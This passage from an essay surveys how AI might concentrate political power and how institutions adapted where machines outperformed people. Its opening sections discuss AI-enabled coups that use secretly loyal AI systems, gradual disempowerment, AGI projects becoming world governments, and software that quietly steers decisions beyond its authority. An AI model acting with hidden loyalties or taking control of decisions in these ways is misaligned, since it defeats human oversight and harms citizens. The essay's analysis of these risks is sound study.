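4. So AI can remove people's leverage, and with it much of the reason rulers have to serve them.

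In 1997, Gubrud worried about an army with nobody in it to refuse orders. More recent versions of this concern differ in who gains power and in how much human work AI would have to replace.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the broadest account of how AI could reduce citizens' influence over the state. Citizens have influence because they vote, but also because the state needs them. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably willing to cooperate. The paper compares a future AI-funded state to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. In this account, no one has to plan a takeover. Ministries automate to save money, armies automate because their rivals have, and eventually even politicians may no longer control what the state does.

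*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a future in which people stay in charge, at least for a while, but only a few of them hold power. States and companies that earn their income from AI would lose their reason to invest in everyone else. For example, parents may always want human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. The argument assumes that AI and robots can do the vast majority of paid work.

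Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, discusses a similar outcome, which he calls a tail risk. He adds that rich families might stop needing the market. A family that owns a car factory now pays several taxes as it sells cars and spends the profit on food and servants. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and cleaned its house, there would be no transactions to tax.

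*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Plotters could instead rely on AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader or built with secret loyalties, or they could have sole access to the AI capabilities needed to plan a coup. This could happen without other people losing their jobs to AI.

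Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) goes furthest, considering the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes the de facto government of the world. This would require both AGI and an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that the leading project gets far ahead of everyone else.

| Version | Who gains power | What AI must replace | Would domain systems be enough? |
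|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | perhaps no person at all | most work in the economy, culture and the state | only a very large collection |
| Intelligence curse | owners of AI, and states that tax them | most paid work, including physical work | only a very large collection, with robots |
| AI-enabled coup | a small group | the soldiers, officials and planners a coup needs | quite possibly |
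| First AGI project | whoever controls the project | nearly everything, before rivals catch up | no |

### Whether leverage comes from work

Oil states are the main evidence for the claim that rulers neglect people they don't need. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

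Neither ruler relied much on ordinary people's work, yet one spent heavily on them. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so their spending depends on the threats they see. People can therefore have leverage over a ruler who doesn't need their labour if he has some reason to fear them.

Pensioners are a more ordinary example. Most do no paid work, but Carvalho points out that ending Social Security would be dangerous for an American politician. Pensioners' leverage comes from their votes, which have force because officials count them honestly and soldiers obey the winner. Those officials and soldiers are people who could refuse to do otherwise.

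Automating the economy wouldn't be enough to remove people's leverage over governments. AI would also have to take over the jobs in which people can threaten a government or refuse its orders. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, but it is still a democracy and still needs people to do jobs such as policing.

### Taxes and administration

Collecting taxes is a different function from earning the income that the state taxes. A domain system could do much of the collecting, though it would need a competent agency to act on its results. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on the findings.

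Citizens have more leverage over a state when more of its revenue comes from their wages and spending. Suppose a state raises 80% of its revenue from these and 20% from the profits of automated companies. A strike that halves people's wages and spending costs it 40% of its revenue. If the proportions are reversed, the same strike costs it 10%. This leverage shrinks gradually as machines earn more, so it can start to fall long before AGI, but it wouldn't disappear until machines did almost everything. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Most rich states are therefore far from relying on AI profits for their revenue, and Drago and Laine suggest watching this share for signs of change.

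Governments regulate most of the economy, so administration covers nearly as many subjects as the economy does. Replacing every official would therefore take AGI or a huge number of domain-specific systems. Most of the systems in a US government inventory of more than 1,000 uses of AI, begun in 2023, gathered data, simplified it or supported a person's decision. Bullock and colleagues found no agents doing varied and complex work by themselves. Their finding predates the current models, but even the best of these failed most of its attempts at two-day office tasks. However, a ruler who only wants to stay in power might need only a working tax office, a payments system and a police force, each of which is much closer to a single domain.

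### Police and soldiers

The evidence for a single-domain system is strongest in policing. Carvalho cites Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying face-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. The software only recognises faces, so the state still needs officers to make arrests, but it may need fewer of them.

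The number of people needed to carry out an order matters because any of them might refuse. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd fails if anyone involved refuses, and each person has an independent 1% chance of refusing. With 500 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. With 20 people, it is about 82%, and a ruler can choose 20 people much more carefully than 500. In practice one refusal rarely stops an army, but the same logic applies if it takes ten. So a government can escape this check without automating every military job.

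A set of domain systems for flying drones, recognising targets and planning supplies could bring the number of people a ruler needs down that far. Repairs and transport are harder to automate, so a ruler would need capable robots or trusted people for those tasks.

It is less clear that this makes coups easier. Drago and Laine note that a coup would need fewer people to cooperate, but that software can restrict who may give orders more tightly than custom does. A general attempting a coup would be better off with loyal soldiers than with drones that only accept commands from the defence ministry. The greater danger probably comes from a leader who already controls the permissions.

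### Persuasion

Rulers could also keep people's consent by changing their opinions. Persuasion is a bounded task, and AI is already better at it than experts. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*).

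A government that wanted to manufacture consent might prefer to do it without anyone noticing, but covert persuasion had little effect in one experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study of 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's position whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

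Secret persuasion therefore looks like a poor substitute for consent, at least in this form and on this issue. Open persuasion is much more powerful, but citizens can decline to take part, and the opposition can use the same models. A state that controlled every chatbot and news site in the country wouldn't have that problem, but neither study tested this. A domain system may already persuade well enough for a ruler's purposes, but it gives him a lasting advantage only if he can keep it from his opponents.

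### Why people might keep their leverage

AI may spread power rather than concentrate it. Carvalho thought this had become more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that suggested advanced AI could be cheap. If anyone can run AGI, no company can threaten a country by cutting off its access. But he argues that citizens could lose their leverage however competitive the AI industry is. A factory worker with an excellent free model can organise a campaign and check what officials tell her, but she can't stop production by going on strike if the factory runs without workers.

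Machines also need people to build, power and repair them. Forethought notes that other countries could put pressure on the leading AI power by threatening to withhold parts needed to make chips, or even threatening war. This is real leverage, but it belongs to foreign governments and a fairly small number of engineers. Oil states also need people to extract their oil, but this has given most of their citizens very little power.

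In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that writers like Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide toward disaster without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that all make the problem worse. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, perhaps before the technology arrives. Just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", even if the AI never appears. The bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence may be an early sign of this resistance.

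Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that people's losses in one area weaken their resistance in others, because a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect the public to resist, but not to expect that it will succeed.

According to Carvalho, European elites gave up some wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries to prevent unrest, which threatened industrial production and their own safety. Workers won those concessions while industry still needed their labor. If the argument from dependence is right, people should secure legal protections before machines can replace them, because they will have less bargaining power afterward.

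Even successful protections could have a drawback. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them. Giving people shares in the companies might leave them more independent, but only as long as courts protected their property.

### States that fall behind

A government that refused to automate to avoid these dangers could drift toward the other side of the corridor. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI might spread faster among companies, criminals and private citizens than among officials. AI could help a firm design financial arrangements too complex for tax inspectors to follow, and billions of AI agents could do more than any regulator can monitor. People might then turn to private organisations for things the state used to provide.

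Such a state could also run out of money. Carvalho expects countries outside the US to lose income tax as AI replaces their workers, and to struggle to tax the American companies that supply the AI, since those companies can record their profits in tax havens. This is a gap in the comparison with oil states, whose governments are independent of their citizens because they receive the oil money. A government that lost its citizens' taxes without gaining any AI income would be poor, and probably easier for a foreign company to pressure.

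Force still gives some states an advantage over AI companies. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government has far more hard power and can monitor the company or take control of it. The US government's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 is consistent with this, though a small country that rents its AI from abroad couldn't have done the same.

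None of this requires AGI. A program that was superb at hiding income and had no other abilities could seriously damage a tax system. An equally good program for finding hidden income might repair the damage, if the tax office bought one in time and had staff to act on the results.

### Weaker institutions without AGI

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that existing AI already endangers institutions. They say it erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another, and that universities, the free press and the rule of law can't survive without the things it damages. For example, a junior official who lets a model draft every memo may never learn to spot a bad one. She also has less reason to ask an older colleague, who might have told her that the policy itself was a mistake.

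The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion seems too strong. Virginia's experience with risk scores suggests that institutions don't always come to rely on the tools they adopt. Whether an office loses its expertise probably depends on whether its staff still do enough of the work themselves to stay good at it.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a less visible loss, in which leaders keep the right to decide but no longer control what they decide about. Its model is imperial China, where Tang emperors, after a rebellion, used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. Over time these messengers gained the authority to prioritize some reports and delay others, and they eventually became more powerful than the chancellor. They didn't always need to forge reports, because the emperor couldn't act on one he hadn't seen.

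The situation is similar for software that ranks documents and drafts recommendations. If a minister receives 200 submissions a day and reads only the 20 that a program ranks highest, the ranking largely sets the government's agenda. The program can have this effect without ambition or general intelligence, as long as it is good enough that checking its work seems like a waste of time.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Efficient bureaucracies may deal with failures internally, so that voters never hear about them, or they may have fewer failures. The data can't easily distinguish between these explanations, and Niu presents the comparison only as a check on whether the idea is plausible.

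Niu recommends adding extra steps to official work so that people can check what the software has done. For example, a minister could read ten submissions a week, chosen at random from those the software ranked last. If several turned out to be important, the minister would know that the software had been making decisions it had no authority to make.

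## What institutions did where machines overtook people

In a few fields, machines already match or beat the best people at the central task, and institutions in those fields have had to respond. Their responses are useful evidence in the dispute over how quickly AI will change institutions in general.

### Does capability or adaptation set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people and organisations determine how quickly AI is adopted, however good the technology is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. The benefits of electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. As *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* explains, a factory gained little by swapping its steam engine for one big electric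 motor. To gain more, the owner had to give each machine its own motor, then rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays between a new AI method, a product that uses it, and widespread use of the product. Testing is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a program from the health-records company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each organisation may have to work out for itself how to use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. These figures are now very old, but they show that many people can use a tool without relying on it for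 much of their work.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, and that these limits would remain even if AI began to improve itself. For example, a model can't get a medical licence by improving its own design.

Even so, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They give the example of AI that discovers drugs faster, when those drugs must still spend years in clinical trials. Many sceptics would end their argument with that delay, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials can be made faster too. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

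The best reply is that AGI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign a factory. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AGI to a skilled and enterprising immigrant. Such people quickly find a place in the economy without anyone having to reorganise it for them. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a human employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. A firm could also copy an AI worker it liked, with no risk of a bad hire. Patel thinks firms don't use AI for most of their work because it can't yet do it, and that blaming slow adoption is just an excuse.

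AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* adds that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis program, but its doctors can consult a chatbot right away without asking permission. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also expects superintelligent AI to help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

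The two sides are partly talking about different delays. A hospital, for example, might want to let software make a decision that doctors make now.

| Step | Without AI's help | If AI does as much of the work as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the software to patient records | 12 months | 1 week |
| Rewrite procedures and train staff | 6 months | 1 month |
| Run a trial and follow the patients for a year | 15 months | 15 months |
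| Get approval from the regulator and the insurer | 9 months | 3 months |
| Total | 42 months | about 19 months |

AI more than halves the delay here, but it can't shorten a year of follow-up. A regulator could accept a shorter trial, and Kapoor and colleagues might well approve of that. So the disagreement is largely about how much of the delay is spent working and how much is spent waiting for events or permission.

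The comparison with immigrants supports both sides. An experienced programmer who moves to the United States can be useful within weeks, but an experienced surgeon usually has to repeat years of supervised training before operating, even though no one doubts the surgeon's general intelligence.

Fields where machines are clearly better than people offer a fairer test of the two views than ordinary offices do. If an ordinary firm hasn't adopted AI, it may be slow to change, or it may have tried AI and found it wasn't good enough.

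### Chess

The reigning world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a commercial program, nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Today's engines are far stronger than either.

For a while, people could still improve on a chess engine's play by working with it. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say the human in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the engine. They attribute this to chess rewarding fast calculation, which few other jobs require.

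The International Chess Federation, FIDE, bans engines from its competitions. In the 1990s, tournaments stopped adjourning long games overnight because players could consult a computer at home. Players now can't bring phones into the hall. Professionals use engines heavily to prepare but must find their own moves at the board. They can still make a living from chess. The 2024 world championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022.

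Correspondence chess, in which players have days to send each move, allows engines because its international federation could hardly stop people from using them at home. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Engines have therefore done much more damage to correspondence chess than to over-the-board chess, where organizers could keep them out.

Chess is a reassuring precedent for anyone whose customers pay to watch a person do something difficult, but it is less relevant to banks, because hardly anyone pays a bank to watch its analysts work.

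### Line calls and strike calls

Tennis spectators come to watch the players rather than the line judges. In 2006, top tournaments began using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, to settle disputed calls. Line judges still made the initial calls, but players could challenge them.

*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that tennis umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. But the umpires also became more reluctant to call a ball out, so they more often let play continue after a ball had landed out. Comparing only overall error rates would not reveal this drawback of using a machine to check people.

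Full replacement came much later, when the Australian Open dispensed with line judges in 2021 after a pandemic year in which organisers wanted fewer people on court. The men's tour adopted electronic calling across its events in 2025, and Wimbledon followed that summer. Wimbledon had used about 300 line judges and kept around 80 people as match assistants. The chair umpire remains in charge of the match. Soon after the change, the system missed a ball that was clearly out on Centre Court because someone had switched off part of it by mistake, and the umpire had the point replayed. Wimbledon then changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking.

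Tennis is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that new technology spreads slowly. A line call takes a fraction of a second and the rule is very clear, but the men's tour took 19 years to go from the first challenges to electronic calling across the tour. Part of the delay was due to the cost of putting cameras on every court. Even so, most of the line judges eventually lost the work.

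Major League Baseball still has umpires call balls and strikes, but since the start of the 2026 season, a batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call. The umpire's call is then checked against a tracking system, whose result is final. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed.

In the league's spring trial in 2025, the two teams together made about four challenges a game, and about half succeeded. Public estimates suggest that umpires call roughly 94% of pitches correctly. At that rate, an umpire who judges 150 pitches in a game gets nine wrong, and challenges correct about two of them. The league has a machine that could correct nearly all nine, but it has chosen not to use it that way. However, players presumably save their challenges for the calls that matter most.

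Major League Baseball tried fully automated ball and strike calls in the minor leagues, where players and fans tended to prefer a system that let players challenge the umpire's calls. One reason is that full automation would make "framing" worthless, the skill catchers practise of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. So human performance is part of what people value in baseball, even on a call that most people want the umpire to get right.

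Automation also forced the league to define the strike zone more precisely. The rulebook defines it by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees, and umpires differ in how they apply that definition. The tracking system sets the top at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%, which for a six-foot batter is 38.5 inches and 19.4 inches above the ground. Someone had to choose those percentages, and slightly different ones would help pitchers or batters in every game.

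### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center is a harder case because its forecasts affect whether people leave their homes. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center first used Google DeepMind's AI model in its official forecasts in 2025. New models usually need years of refinement, but this one was among the best by the end of that year's hurricane season.

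Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compares storm forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than every other publicly available model, and more accurately than the center's forecasters by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten the forecasters at most lead times in 2025. It only matched them in predicting storm strength, and a program that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

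In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm made landfall there, near Destin. A single storm is weak evidence, but this result fits the pattern of two seasons.

The center's forecasters see the model's output before they issue their own forecast, so they could match its accuracy by copying it. They don't, because they want each forecast to be consistent with the last. Suppose a county needs two days to evacuate. If the noon forecast puts it in a storm's path, the six o'clock forecast takes it out and the midnight forecast puts it back, officials could waste half a day or order people out twice. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid this. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the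 lowest track errors, but at first its forecasts shifted far more than the official ones.

This is a sensible reason to smooth the forecasts, but a weaker reason to have people do the smoothing, because a program could average the model's last few runs. Someone could test whether that average was steadier and more accurate than the official forecast.

A better reason to keep forecasters is that somebody has to know which model to trust for which task. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but it predicted their strength worse than a simple guess from past climate. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut its strength errors by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, makes the same general point about DeepMind's rivals.

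Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) explains that Google has also made its model openly available, so a television station or an insurer can run it too. The center no longer has the best forecast of a storm's path, but it still issues the official one. It adopted the model quickly, partly because doing so changed nobody's authority. Its forecasters already compared many models several times a day, and they added this one.

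### Radiology

AI has not replaced radiologists, despite a confident prediction that it would. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The following year, Stanford researchers reported that a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than a small group of radiologists.

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. By then, American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, but radiologists still read the scans and signed the reports.

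Patel could explain the pace by saying that the programs weren't good enough. Mousa notes that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals outside its training data, and that many models detect only one or a few conditions. Such a program may beat people on a benchmark, but it hasn't overtaken them across the domain. Narayanan and Kapoor could instead point to regulators, to insurers who won't cover diagnoses made by software alone, and to the rest of the job, since radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, by one estimate Mousa cites. The evidence doesn't favor either explanation, and both are probably true.

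Hospitals can move quickly when someone pays them to, as they did with an earlier generation of software. In 2002, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for mammograms read with computer-aided detection. By 2008, about three-quarters of screening mammograms used it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) later found no improvement in accuracy. Tennis took much longer to replace its line judges with a program that did help.

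Some of the work is now shifting to software. In the Swedish screening trial, one radiologist safely read many scans that two would otherwise have read. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and passes anything doubtful to a person. If programs like these spread, radiologists could lose many easy scans before any hard ones. Whether they lose jobs depends on how many more scans doctors order, and so far demand for scans has grown faster than software has reduced the work.

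### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, too long for any person to referee, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the community that maintains Lean certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, a team of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct.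 Hales then led a project to produce a version that a computer could check, and the project finished in 2014.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses, for example, the Riemann hypothesis. That requires carefully reading a few definitions, which is much easier than reading the proof.

Many other results lack this protection. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45% of the manuscripts have computer-checkable code. That leaves roughly 400 for people to check. At 20 hours each, which is optimistic for research mathematics, they would take one referee about four years of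 full-time work. Journals can't keep up with this, so they have a strong incentive to ask for a Lean proof before anyone reads a paper.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI's mass release, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The survey measures expectations, which can be wrong, as they were for medical students who avoided radiology in 2016 because of AI. But young mathematicians have an additional reason to worry, because hiring committees judge them largely on the theorems they have proved.

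Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would leave people far behind at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Proving theorems now looks like one of those few. In a later essay, Kapoor and colleagues give a better explanation of why mathematics moved so fast, which is that AI has improved much more on tasks with easily verified answers than on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Choosing which problems are worth solving is also open-ended, and it may become a larger part of a mathematician's job, though it isn't clear how many people universities will pay to do it.

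### Conditions that went with fast change

| Case | Can people check results cheaply? | Who answers for an error? | Is human performance the point? | Does one body control the rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | the player | yes | largely, for official events | engines barred from play but used in training |
| Tennis line calls | yes, with cameras | the tournament | no | a few bodies do | machines replaced most line judges |
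| Baseball strike calls | yes, with cameras | the league | partly | yes | umpires decide, and players can appeal to a machine |
| Hurricane forecasts | yes, within days | a government agency | no | yes, for official forecasts | forecasters use the model and issue the forecast |
| Radiology | often not | the radiologist and the hospital | no | no | more radiologists, who use some AI |
| Mathematics | yes, if the proof is in Lean | the author, mainly in reputation | partly | no | experts accept machine proofs within days |

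How quickly people accept a machine's results seems to depend mostly on how easy the results are to check. People can easily tell when a machine is right about a line call, a storm track or a Lean proof, but a tumour missed in radiology may not come to light for years. Ease of checking doesn't determine who makes the decisions, however. Baseball, for example, kept its umpires even though it could check every pitch.

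A better guide to who keeps their job is whether people value the human performance itself. That protects chess players almost completely but doesn't protect line judges at all. Mathematicians are somewhere in between, because many of them value understanding a proof, while an engineer who uses the theorem only needs it to be true.

A single rule-making body can change a whole field at once, whether by excluding machines, as FIDE did in chess, or by adopting them, as the men's tennis tour did. Mathematics has no such body and changed faster than chess or tennis. Liability probably slows change in radiology, since a hospital that dismissed its radiologists would have to defend the software's mistakes in court. But radiology also has several sets of rule-makers, and its results are the hardest to check of these cases. Either of those could also explain why it is different.

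The table leaves out whether the institution was already prepared to use the machine. The hurricane center was already comparing models, and mathematicians had spent years building Lean and its library of basic results. Both seemed to respond very quickly in 2026, partly because of this earlier work.

Five fields are too few to establish any of this firmly. Even with yes-or-no answers, the four conditions in the table have 16 possible combinations, and the table has only six rows. These are also well-known cases, and people remember a field either because machines took it over dramatically or because they surprisingly didn't. A fairer test would start with a list of tasks where machines passed a fixed human baseline in, say, 2015, and then follow all of them.

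The cases are even weaker evidence about AGI, because most of the machines were domain systems. Hawk-Eye could not negotiate with an umpires' union, so the 19 years it took in tennis may be a poor guide to how long a general system would take. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. By contrast, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

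Mathematics is the only one of the five where general models did much of the adapting themselves. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later the proof had been translated into Lean. Hales's project had needed more than a decade for the same kind of translation. Patel and the AI Futures Project would predict this speedup, at least for the part of the delay that consists of work. The rest of the field still moves at its old speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication in a suitable outlet and then a wait of at least two years.
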